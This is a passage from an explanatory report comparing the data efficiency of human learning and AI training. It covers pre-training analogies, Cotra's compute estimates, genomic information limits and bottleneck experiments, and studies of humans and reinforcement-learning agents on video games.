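The evidence for the 90 per cent is suggestive at best. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. But experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether babies who stick out their tongues when an adult does are imitating the adult, since babies also do it in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. Experiments on older babies are also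 hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn. Byrnes also points out that the cortex looks much the same all over, although different parts handle vision, speech and planning. A single learning algorithm with different inputs would explain that. He says he isn't sure whether his hypothesis is mainstream among neuroscientists.

If he is right, the zebra's first run depends mostly on its brainstem, so it is weak evidence about how much of language or reasoning is innate.

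Evolution would still have given the child more than a learning algorithm, because a learner also needs an objective. Byrnes imagines a bird with an innate sense of what a good song sounds like but no innate recipe for singing one. The bird learns by trial and error, and its brainstem evaluates each attempt. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly proposes that evolution built many specialized cost functions (the equivalent of a loss) that train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. A language model in pre-training has just one, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Better-chosen objectives could be one way the genome reduces the data a child needs without containing any knowledge of the world.

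Pope, too, finds human learning a more useful comparison than evolution, and argued for this in an earlier post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, though in the later post he calls being more informative than evolution a "stupidly low bar". On his account, someone born in a city is a fresh training run of much the same program on different data, and inherits no neural connections trained on the savannah. This corrects the claim, sometimes made, that evolution trained humans on the savannah and then deployed them in cities.

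Childhood is a better match for pre-training when counting data, because both fill in the connections of a single learner and neither passes them on to a new one. All the training tokens therefore count, so a 15-trillion-token model does get about 110,000 times as much data as a 13-year-old. The learning program, its objectives or the kind of data must explain the difference, and evolution may have shaped the first two.

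### Pre-training as an outer loop

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern describes a pattern in evolution, business and machine learning, in which a slow outer loop trains a fast inner loop. The outer loop needs many examples, but it is driven by real outcomes such as death or bankruptcy. The inner loop needs few examples but can be misguided. If learning has this structure, the inner loop is efficient only because a very inefficient outer loop trained it.

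The 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, by Brown and colleagues, describes pre-training as an outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop. Patel compared this to evolution, saying that gradient descent produces a learner that then learns by some other process, as an evolved brain does during its life. Karpathy wasn't so sure that the process is different. He recalled experiments in which networks learned to fit a line to the points in their input, and researchers found something resembling gradient descent inside the networks.

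Patel wonders whether the two loops differ in how much they retain. The parameters of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 store about 0.07 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. While the same model reads an input, it keeps 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token, about 35 million times as much. This may help explain why a model can discuss a chapter in its input so much better than one from its training data. But the 320 kilobytes don't measure how much the model has learned from the token, because a token takes only about 16 bits to store. Nearly all the rest must be what the network adds, based on what its parameters already contain.

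This mapping can make the data gap disappear or even reverse. An input of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, less than a hundredth of what a 13-year-old has encountered. Counting only those words would make the model over a hundred times as data-efficient as the child, which is absurd because nearly everything the model can do with them comes from pre-training. The mapping is fair only for tasks that the model hasn't already learned in pre-training.

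The imbalance between the two loops is also much smaller than in evolution. By Pope's count, a brain makes over a billion updates for each step of natural selection. Researchers have tried this kind of nested training on a small scale. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer one, and a later study removed almost all of the inner loop's computation and got about the same performance.

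What a model learns in context is lost when the conversation ends, much as what an animal without culture learns is lost when it dies. Karpathy mentions a partial remedy, which is to let the model keep notes in a file and reread them next time. Byrnes thinks something more basic is missing. When people think through a hard question, what they work out in the first few minutes changes the knowledge they use in the next few. Without those constant updates, he says, a person would be like an amnesiac.

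### Sutton's objection to imitation

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks pre-training is the wrong kind of learning to compare with an animal's. In his interview with Patel, he says that animals learn by trying things and by predicting what will happen, and that they never get examples of the correct action. Nobody shows a baby which way to move her eyes, for example. He says supervised learning, where the learner gets the correct output for each input, doesn't happen in nature. Sutton also believes that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

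Patel replied that children copy the words they hear and that school is training in any ordinary sense. A child who tries a word and gets it wrong also seemed to him much like a network that guesses the wrong token. Sutton called formal schooling an exception. He accepted Henrich's account of how people learn to hunt seals, but regarded such learning as a small addition to prediction and trial and error.

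Karpathy agrees with Sutton on the narrow point that animals watch demonstrations but nobody operates their muscles for them. The nearest case he can think of is an adult holding a child's hand to guide the spoon. He compares a student with a worked solution to a model that has the solution in its input and gets a reward for solving the problem. But he doubts that people use reinforcement learning much for intellectual tasks. Zvi disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because he predicts other people and himself better when he assumes that people do use it, but both views are only impressions.

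Sutton counts prediction among the basic ways animals learn, so his account allows for part of what pre-training does. A child who hears "put your shoes" and expects "on" is making a prediction, which the next word confirms or corrects, and the same happens to a network in pre-training. But when the model generates text, it uses its predicted probabilities to choose its own words, and pre-training never included any consequences of its choices. So the objection is strong against pre-training as preparation for acting in the world, but weaker against it as a way to learn a language.

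Practice with feedback also complicates word counts. When a toddler says "biscuit" and gets a biscuit, the word may teach her more than it would in a sentence she overhears, but both count as one word. Experiments with small models could test whether practice with feedback reduces the amount of language a learner needs.

### What the choice does to a forecast

The choice of mapping can change a forecast by many orders of magnitude. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. She worked through several biological comparisons, including a human lifetime and the whole of evolution.

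For the lifetime, she assumed that a brain does about $10^{15}$ operations a second and takes about $10^9$ seconds, or 32 years, to grow up and learn. For evolution, she estimated the computation in all the nervous systems on Earth at any one moment and multiplied it by the time since the first neurons:

$$\text{lifetime: } 10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \qquad \text{evolution: } 10^{25} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41}$$

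To compare a training run with these totals, we can estimate its compute using a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The largest Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives $3.6 \times 10^{25}$, close to the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ that Meta published.

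| | Operations | Relative to one lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | about a third |
| One human lifetime (Cotra) | $10^{24}$ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 38 times |
| All of evolution (Cotra) | $10^{41}$ | $10^{17}$ times |

If pre-training corresponds to a human lifetime, then by 2024 at the latest, developers had run one that used more computation than a person's brain does in a lifetime. A shortage of computation then can't explain why a model needs so much more data than a person, and the learning program and the data are more likely causes. If pre-training also has to accomplish what evolution did, the same run used less than a quadrillionth of the computation required, and computation would have to double another 51 times to reach that amount.

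The lifetime figure is uncertain enough to change the comparison with the Llama run. If a brain does $10^{17}$ operations a second instead of $10^{15}$, a lifetime comes to $10^{26}$ operations, almost three times as many as the run used. No such adjustment would bring the evolution figure within reach. But there is no clear reason why anyone would have to match it, because most of those operations took place in animals that were under no pressure to become more intelligent, and their offspring did not inherit what they learned. Byrnes compares the problem with flight. Engineers built flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by breeding generations of random body plans until one of them flew.

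The evolution figure measures the work that nervous systems did, so it also isn't a direct measure of data. A newborn benefits from that work only to the extent that it affected the genome. However many operations evolution took, a child can't inherit more information than the genome and the rest of the fertilized egg can hold.

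## Measuring how much the genome can hand down

DNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, so each position in it can store at most two bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, or base pairs:

$$3.1 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6.2 \times 10^{9} \text{ bits} \approx 0.78 \text{ gigabytes}$$

A child gets two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little information. The fertilized egg also contains the machinery that reads the genes, but selection works almost entirely on differences in DNA. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which counts one byte per base pair, though a byte can hold four. The smaller, correct figure strengthens his argument that the genome is too small to hold a trained network.

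Much of the genome seems to do nothing for the organism. Patel notes that only one or two per cent of it codes for proteins, though some of the rest controls when and where genes are active. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) say that at least 7 per cent is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there tend to make the organism less fit. Seven per cent of the genome is about 49 megabytes, or $4 \times 10^8$ bits, as much as the text of 80 English books.

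Peck and Waxman call this estimate naive and show that counting this way can give far too high a number. In one computer model of evolution, the effect of every position in the genome depends on all the others. A random genome of five million positions then stops evolving after about 17 helpful mutations, because any further single change would do harm. All five million positions are now under purifying selection, so the count gives ten million bits. Yet selection has altered only about one position in 300,000, and the rest are as random as at the start. Real genes also interact, though less than in this model.

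The count can also miss information. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) points out that selection can spread a single bit over many positions, each with an effect too weak to stand out. The paper says only that the genome probably contains far less than its maximum of six billion bits. The 49 megabytes is therefore a rough guide, and an unknown part of it concerns parts of the body other than the brain, such as the liver and bones.

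### A wiring diagram too long for the genes

How much information would it take to list the connections of an adult brain? Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, assumed $10^{11}$ neurons with about a thousand connections each. To say which neuron a connection leads to, one has to pick out one of $10^{11}$, which takes about 37 bits:

$$10^{14} \text{ connections} \times 37 \text{ bits} = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

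That is about 460 terabytes, or 600,000 times the genome's capacity, even without recording how strong each connection is. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

Small animals' genomes have room to list every connection between their neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with a yes or no for every pair takes only about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million. A mammal's genome is too small for such a table, so it has to specify rules for wiring, which can be much shorter than a full list of connections. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

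Zador thinks such rules account for most of what animals do. Spiders, for example, are ready to hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the burrow of its own kind. Often genes supply a framework that experience fills in. As soon as young rats first explore an open space outside the nest, their brains form a map of it, using cells that each respond to one place. The tendency to make such maps is innate, but the rats have to learn what goes on them.

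He also thinks the bottleneck may be useful, because only rules general enough to serve in many parts of the brain can get through it, and general rules are more likely to work in new situations. His evidence is that the genome could have been bigger, since the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. But if most of our own genome is unused, lack of space is unlikely to be what limits the knowledge it holds. A simpler explanation is that animals cannot write what they learn into their genes, so everything innate has to come from selection.

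### Growing a network from a smaller one

A short set of rules can describe a grid, but a grid can't do much. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a short description can also produce a network with a particular skill. They used a large network to do the task and a small one as its genome. The small network took the labels of any two neurons in the large one and computed the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair built the whole large network.

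To find a good genome, they trained the large network for a while, then trained the small one to reproduce its connections. They rebuilt the large network from the small one, trained it some more, and repeated the cycle, 500 times for handwritten digits. Then they tested a newly rebuilt large network before training it on any examples.

| Task | Connections and other parameters in the large network | Compression | Score before any training | Score of an ordinary network after full training |
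|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | about 3,500 times | close to full performance | full performance |

Guessing gets 10 per cent right in the first three rows. The small network that produced the 94 per cent result had fewer than 2,000 parameters, so it could not have stored each of the 636,010 connections separately.

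Shuvaev and colleagues were surprised to find that, with the photographs, the rebuilt network learned no faster than an ordinary one. It started at a higher level and then improved at the same pace as a network that had reached that level by training. This kind of inheritance therefore reduces $n$ by only the number of examples needed to reach that starting level.

The results on new tasks were mixed. A network built for handwritten digits learned to sort pictures of clothes slightly more slowly than a random one, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. But a network built for the photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data, compared with 20 for a random one. An uncompressed copy of the trained network did equally well, but it passed on 92 times as many numbers. So compression had kept nearly everything useful for the second task.

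In one experiment, compression may have kept only the useful behaviour. A simulated cheetah that learned to run from scratch often ended up sliding along on its back or chin, which earned a high score. Cheetahs built from a compressed genome ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues made gravity 50 per cent stronger, these cheetahs also adapted sooner than uncompressed ones. That fits Zador's idea that a bottleneck removes tricks that work in only one setting. However, the compression was only 4.9-fold.

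Even the 3,500-fold compression of BeamRider falls far short of the 600,000-fold compression a human brain would need, though larger networks may well be easier to compress. Shuvaev and colleagues also acknowledge that their method copies what the large network has learned back into the genome in every round, which animals can't do. The experiments show that a short description can contain a skill, but natural selection might be too slow to find one.

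### How fast selection can write

Suppose one animal in 1,024 carries a useful variant of a gene, and selection spreads it to the whole population. The variant's frequency has doubled ten times, which counts as a gain of ten bits of information. For the variant to spread, the animals without it must leave fewer descendants. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane called the total of these losses the cost of natural selection. The geneticist Motoo Kimura noticed that this cost is exactly the information gained, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts.

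A species can survive only so many losses in a generation, which limits how fast selection can add information to its genome. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, used a typical value of 0.199 for these losses, equivalent to about 0.29 bits a generation. He estimated that higher animals had gained roughly $10^8$ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. That is about 12 megabytes for everything that distinguishes a mammal from its early Cambrian ancestors.

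At Kimura's rate there is very little room for anything specifically human. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago, or about 250,000 generations:

$$250{,}000 \times 0.29 \text{ bits} \approx 72{,}500 \text{ bits} \approx 9 \text{ kilobytes}$$

Later work has loosened the limit a great deal. In his 2003 textbook on information theory, the physicist David MacKay argued that a population gains about one bit a generation if new variants come only from mutation, but far more if its members reproduce sexually. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* gives the reasoning. Fitness here is the number of good variants an animal carries at $G$ positions. Sex shuffles the variants at random, so the number differs between animals by about $\sqrt{G}$. If the less fit half of the population dies, the average rises by roughly $\sqrt{G}$ variants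 in one generation. With $G$ at 400 million, that would be 20,000 bits.

This is almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that the effects of good variants add up. In Peck and Waxman's account, positions interact throughout the genome. If a variant helps one animal and harms another, shuffling destroys good combinations as well as bad ones.

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that doesn't depend on that assumption:

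$$\text{bits gained per generation} \le k \, N \, C$$

$N$ is the size of the population, $C$ measures in bits how much its members differ in fitness, and $k$ is 1 for asexual species or 2 if selection acts on both parents. For a sexual species with 10,000 members and a $C$ of 0.1, the limit is 2,000 bits a generation. Kimura's limit was much stricter because his calculation left out chance. A weakly useful variant spreads mostly by luck, and selection needs to add only a little. Under very strong selection, one unit of $C$ yields one bit, while under weak selection it can yield up to $N$ bits.

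Information gained in this way is spread thinly across many positions. In one of their simulations, selection acted weakly on 1,000 positions in a population of 40. It made the better variant more common at each position, but stored only 0.088 bits there, compared with a full bit if the better variant were always present. Together, the 1,000 positions stored 88 bits with very little selection.

Over the 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, a limit of 2,000 bits per generation adds up to about 60 megabytes, more than the naive estimate for the entire genome. Nobody thinks selection came close to that. The true figure for the human lineage is between a few kilobytes and tens of megabytes, a range too wide to rule out much. Over the whole history of animals, though, even Kimura's strict limit allows $10^8$ bits.

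### What a small inheritance can be worth

Patel compares the genome with frontier models, whose parameters take up terabytes, and concludes that evolution can't have done the equivalent of pre-training. This is sound as an argument about storage, but it doesn't show that evolution explains little of the data gap, because we can't tell from the size of an inheritance how much data it saves.

In one special case the two are closely linked. Imagine two learners predicting the same text. The first has inherited useful expectations about language that take $B$ bits to write down. The second has inherited nothing specific, but it is an ideal Bayesian learner. It starts by giving every possible set of expectations a small prior probability, which for a set that takes $B$ bits to write down is $2^{-B}$. The probability that the second learner assigns to the whole text is then at least $2^{-B}$ times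 the probability that the first assigns to it. Since surprise is the negative logarithm of probability,

$$\text{total loss without the inheritance} \le \text{total loss with it} + B$$

If the useful set is one of 1,024 equally likely sets, $B$ is 10, and the second learner ends up at most 10 bits behind, however long the text is.

To compare this limit with the genome, we need to know how large a head start is at issue. A rough answer comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to predict a language model's loss from its size and its training data. One term of the formula, $410.7 / D^{0.28}$, is the extra loss per token that a model suffers because it has trained on only $D$ tokens instead of an endless supply. It is in natural units, and dividing by $\ln 2$ turns it into bits. Adding it up over the first $10^8$ tokens, or about 75 million words,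 gives everything a learner could possibly have saved on that much text by knowing from the start what more text would have taught it:

$$\frac{1}{\ln 2} \int_0^{10^8} \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}} \, dD = \frac{410.7 \times (10^8)^{0.72}}{0.72 \times \ln 2} \approx 5 \times 10^8 \text{ bits}$$

This sum is this report's own calculation, not a published estimate. It applies the law far outside the range of the original training runs, which used billions of tokens. The formula gives an absurd loss at the first token, but the first half-million tokens contribute only about 2 per cent of the total. The constants from a 2024 reanalysis of the same runs give nearly the same answer.

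Five hundred million bits is about 60 megabytes, less than a tenth of what the genome can hold. So the genome could hold the whole head start, even though it is far too small to hold the brain's connections. There is much less room if only 49 megabytes of the genome are functional and most of that is for other organs. But the 60 megabytes include English vocabulary and facts about the world, which every child has to learn, so evolution would need to supply less than that, by an unknown amount.

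The same limit also works against the idea that children inherit knowledge that models lack. After 15 trillion tokens, the formula says that a model could still gain about 0.1 bits per token from unlimited further text. Suppose a model lags behind a better-informed learner by that much on every token. If it were an ideal learner, and lacked everything that a full genome could contain, the lag could last for at most

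$$\frac{6.2 \times 10^{9} \text{ bits}}{0.1 \text{ bits per token}} = 62 \text{ billion tokens}$$

before its total loss broke the limit. That is about 600 times what the child gets, and models get over a hundred thousand times as much. A smaller lag could last longer, but would matter less. Inherited knowledge could therefore explain a gap of several hundredfold between ideal learners. For the rest, we have to look at how much the extra data teaches the model that no child knows, and at the fact that neural networks are not ideal learners.

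Gradient descent doesn't weigh all possible explanations at once, and it can hardly ever find some simple patterns. For example, a program a few hundred bits long can print a sequence of ones and zeros that looks exactly like coin tosses. An ideal learner would lose a few hundred bits and then predict every later digit. A network would almost certainly never work out the program, so it would lose one bit per digit for the whole sequence. Inheriting the program's few hundred bits would have saved the network nearly a million bits after a million digits.

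Sequences like that are rare in nature, but image recognition is a more practical case. A network with no built-in assumptions about pictures has to learn what a cat looks like separately for each place in the picture where a cat might be. If there are 1,000 such places and each takes 100 examples, the network needs 100,000 pictures. With a few lines of code, a designer can make the network use the same detectors everywhere, and then it needs only 100. Zador gives convolutional networks, which have this rule built in, as an example of a constraint that evolution would have supplied in an animal.

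Better learning rules can reduce the need for data even more, because they apply to every task the learner meets. If evolution found such a rule, it could explain most of the data gap while taking up a negligible part of the genome. Similarly, Patel thinks evolution probably found the right settings and loss functions for learning, while the equivalent of training the parameters happens within a lifetime. The genome's small size is evidence about *what* evolution supplied, and if that was a short rule, engineers might discover it without repeating evolution's search.

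### What would fit

A wiring plan for the cortex can be short because the cortex looks much the same all over, so the genes that build one area can build the next. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone compared this to computer code in a December 2025 interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. An eight-layer network takes hardly more code to describe than a three-layer one. A larger cortex needs few new genes for the same reason, which may be how the human brain could grow so fast during evolution. Rules for how connections change with experience could be equally short.

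Marblestone thinks the most important part of the inheritance is a set of specialized loss functions, like those Asterisk's essay proposes. He also thinks AI researchers have neglected them. He suspects that evolution set different ones to switch on at different stages of development. An infant might get a reward first for looking at faces, later for meeting someone's eye, and later still for being understood. Together these rewards would act as a curriculum, directing the child's attention to what is most worth learning at each age.

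As Patel remarked, a reward function is often a single line of code, and a thousand of them take up very little space. A thousand lines of 50 characters come to 50 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the naive 49 megabytes. Even the 9 kilobytes that Kimura's limit allows since the split from chimpanzees would be enough for 180 such lines. (Genes are not lines of code, of course, and may express the same thing at greater or lesser length.)

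Explaining how a gene could reward the right things is much harder. Marblestone's example is the shame he would feel if he misdescribed Yann LeCun's theory on a podcast and LeCun were listening. An instinct to avoid offending important people is plausible, but no gene can refer to LeCun or to podcasts. The brain cells that represent them differ from person to person and acquire their meaning only through learning.

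His answer comes from Byrnes's theory, in which the parts of the brain that work from birth steer the parts that have to learn. The steering parts have their own crude senses and innate reactions. For example, they can detect a small, dark thing moving quickly towards the body and make the person flinch. A group of cells in the learning parts, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch shortly before it happens, using input from everything the person has learned so far. If the concept of a spider tends to be active just before a flinch, these cells connect the two. From then on, hearing the word "spider", or being told there's one on their back, is enough to set off the person's reaction.

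In this account, the genes don't need to encode the concept of a spider. They specify the crude detector, the flinch, and a predictor, and the brain learns which concepts go with them. The same arrangement could attach shame to LeCun, if the genes also specify crude detectors for signs that someone is important or displeased.

Some evidence supports this division. Researchers have catalogued the cell types in the mouse brain by which genes are active in each, and Marblestone reports that they found far more types, and stranger ones, in the steering regions than in the cortex. That would make sense if the steering regions contain many purpose-built circuits. To connect one particular group of cells to another without any learning, the genes have to mark both groups, usually with distinctive molecules on the cells' surfaces. Cells with different markers count as different types, so a cortex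 that learns its connections needs fewer types.

But the variety of cells doesn't show what they do, and many of them presumably control breathing, temperature and hunger, which have little to do with learning fast. Patel asked how much of the genome goes into all this, and Marblestone didn't know. Marblestone calls his view a hunch, and Byrnes, whose theory it builds on, expects the missing efficiency to come mainly from a better learning algorithm. One could test the hypothesis by training networks with richer sets of rewards and measuring whether $n$ falls.

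### Skills too recent for evolution

In November 2025 Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and head of Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever accepted that evolution may have helped people greatly with seeing, hearing and moving, which their ancestors depended on for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and their ancestors did not need programming to survive. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, rather than a complicated prior for each kind of task.

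The limits on selection support his premise. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or about 200 generations. At Kimura's rate, selection could have added about 60 bits in that time, even if it had worked on nothing else. The looser limit would allow 400,000 bits, but until recently few people could read, and those who could did not have vastly more children. Selection could not have produced genes for algebra.

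One reply is that new skills reuse old ones. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old" and believed it works only because much older knowledge of seeing and moving supports it. Somebody learning to program already knows how to follow instructions, keep track of things that change, and work out what went wrong. Zador adds that the basic plan of the cortex is about 100 million years old, while modern humans have existed for a few hundred thousand years. On that timescale, language and reason look like small additions to a cortical plan that mice already have.

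The reply weakens Sutskever's argument but doesn't refute it. A pre-trained model also has old skills to reuse, including more practice with language than any person gets. If Patel is right that it still needs hundreds of experts to teach it each new skill, then people must be better at reusing what they already know. The model may also have the wrong old skills, since it learned them from text and not from moving around among objects.

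Evolution may still have played a part in people's ability to program, even though programming is recent, because a general method of learning could be 100 million years old and still work on problems that appeared last century. The argument from recency counts against inherited knowledge of particular subjects. To find out how much of people's learning speed comes from the general method and how much from older skills, researchers would have to give them a task where those skills are of little use.

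## Comparing people and machines on the same unfamiliar task

A fair way to compare two learners is to give them the same new task, vary what they know beforehand, and count how much practice each one needs. In the notation used earlier, the experimenter keeps $T$ and $e$ the same, changes $S$, and measures $n$. Video games suit this design because a programmer can change how a game looks without changing what the player has to do, and a move counts as one unit of experience whether a person or a program makes it.

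### Hiding the clues people rely on

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a platform game in which a small figure has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, but didn't tell them the goal. They then made several altered versions of the game with the same layout and shortest route, and had a different group of 120 people play each version.

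| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the key, door, spikes and monster | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks much like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, with ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
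| Dummy blocks everywhere hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All clues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Losing specific knowledge, such as that keys open doors, slowed people less than losing the general expectation that anything that stands out is worth visiting. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire the more important expectations first. Babies have some notion of an object by two months and group similar things by three to five months, but they don't recognize individual objects quickly until about 18 to 24 months. This order is consistent with the general expectations being innate, though two months is also enough time for babies to learn something.

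In the version with every clue hidden, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the route. So many gave up that the experimenters raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average presumably leaves out those who quit, so the true slowdown was probably more than elevenfold.

Even these players could rely on some prior knowledge, such as that things fall down and that the left arrow moves the figure left. Turning gravity sideways or reversing the keys in the original game raised the completion time to about three minutes. When Dubey and colleagues hid every clue, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

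The learning programs of the time couldn't finish this game, so the comparison with a machine used a smaller game. People finished it in just under a minute, or about 3,000 key inputs. Another group, playing without the helpful pictures, took two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement-learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million inputs for either version. Further versions hid other clues, but the program was not significantly affected until similar things no longer looked alike. It then needed nearly twice as much practice. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the program's convolutional network, which is designed on the assumption that similar-looking things matter in similar ways.

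Without any clues, people needed 20 minutes, or 60,000 inputs at 3,000 a minute. The program needed more than 60 times as many, even though it had the easier game. The visual clues therefore reduced the inputs people needed by a factor of about 11, which leaves a factor of at least 60 to be explained by everything else, including people's knowledge of gravity and arrow keys, their trained eyesight, and perhaps a better way of learning. The experiment can't separate these, and programs have improved since 2018.

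Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, a princess stood in plain view and rewards were hidden in the empty space around her. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Building the clues into a program

If prior knowledge explains much of people's speed, a program with similar knowledge should learn about as fast. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tested this on 90 simple video games, which they also gave to 300 people. Their program, EMPA, starts with the knowledge that the world consists of objects, that some of them move by themselves or pursue goals, that contact can push or destroy things, and that a game ends in a win or a loss. It gets a list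 of the objects and their positions instead of a picture, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize objects in an image.

EMPA treats every possible set of rules as a hypothesis and uses Bayesian inference to find the one that best explains what has happened so far. It explores by planning moves that bring together kinds of object it hasn't yet observed in contact. To win, it simulates the results of its moves under the most probable rules and adds small rewards for getting closer to a goal.

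Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{moves made}}$$

In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 moves, about as fast as the median person, which gives a $\kappa$ of at least 0.005. A standard deep reinforcement-learning program took 250,000 moves to win two levels and never won a third. Even counting only those moves, its $\kappa$ is 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower than EMPA's.

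EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than people on roughly two thirds. The deep-learning program was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People usually finished a game within 1,000 moves, while a program of that kind spends its first 1,000 moves pressing keys at random.

With ten kinds of object, EMPA has over $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible games to choose from. Since $\log_2(3.6 \times 10^{37})$ is about 125, 125 observations that each eliminated half of the remaining games would identify the right one. Several hundred well-chosen moves are enough for that. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random moves, it failed badly at games where the player has to do several things in the right order.

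EMPA has an advantage over people because it describes its hypotheses in a subset of the language in which all 90 games are written. This means the true rules, or something very close to them, are always among its hypotheses. The experiment therefore shows that the right prior can reduce the experience needed to learn a game by a factor of a thousand, without any unusual learning method. It doesn't show how a neural network could acquire such a prior, or that people learn quickly for the same reason.

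### Practising inside a learned simulator

An agent can also reduce the real practice it needs by learning a world model, a network that predicts what each action leads to. It plays for a while, trains the network, and then practises or plans using the predictions. Before each move, the agent in *EfficientZero V2* (2024) samples a few possible actions and simulates what would follow, running more simulations for the promising ones. It also goes back over old games with its latest model, so it can learn from the same real move several times.

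A common test allows 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where a random player scores 0 and the human reference score is 1, one agent had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. This is a remarkable result for so little practice, because the agent started with random parameters.

The agent beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games, but a few huge wins raised its mean. In Asterix it scored 62,000, compared with a human score of 8,500. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for the human. People also scored higher in games with large mazes to explore, where it helps to know in advance what a door or a key is for.

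Minecraft, a building game set in a randomly generated world, takes much more exploration. To get a diamond, a player has to gather materials and make progressively better tools. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports the first agent to do this from scratch, without human examples, within 100 million steps. At the game's 20 steps a second, that is 58 days of continuous play. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, but they already know where diamonds are and how to make the tools, so this isn't a comparison of learners with the same starting knowledge.

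A later version of the agent, Dreamer 4, trained without playing the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it learned a simulator of Minecraft from recordings of people playing, practised inside it, and then found diamonds in the real game. It used a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent and did much better. The recordings still contained 2,500 hours of play by people who knew the game, equivalent to almost seven hours a day for a year. The simulator learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions with key presses recorded for only 100 of those hours.

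Byrnes's objection to AlphaZero's 40 million games applies to these agents too, since practice in a simulator is still training. Whether to count simulated practice depends on the purpose of the comparison. If real practice is slow or dangerous and computation is plentiful, the relevant measure is the number of real moves the agent needs, which world models have greatly reduced. Byrnes accepts this and objects only when people use such agents as evidence that machines now learn as efficiently as brains.

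He seems to be right about that. At one imagined game a minute, 40 million games would take a person 76 years without sleep. Byrnes doesn't find it plausible that the brain runs simulations far faster than real time without our noticing. If he is right, people must be getting more out of each game, real or imagined.

### New facts for a model that already knows a great deal

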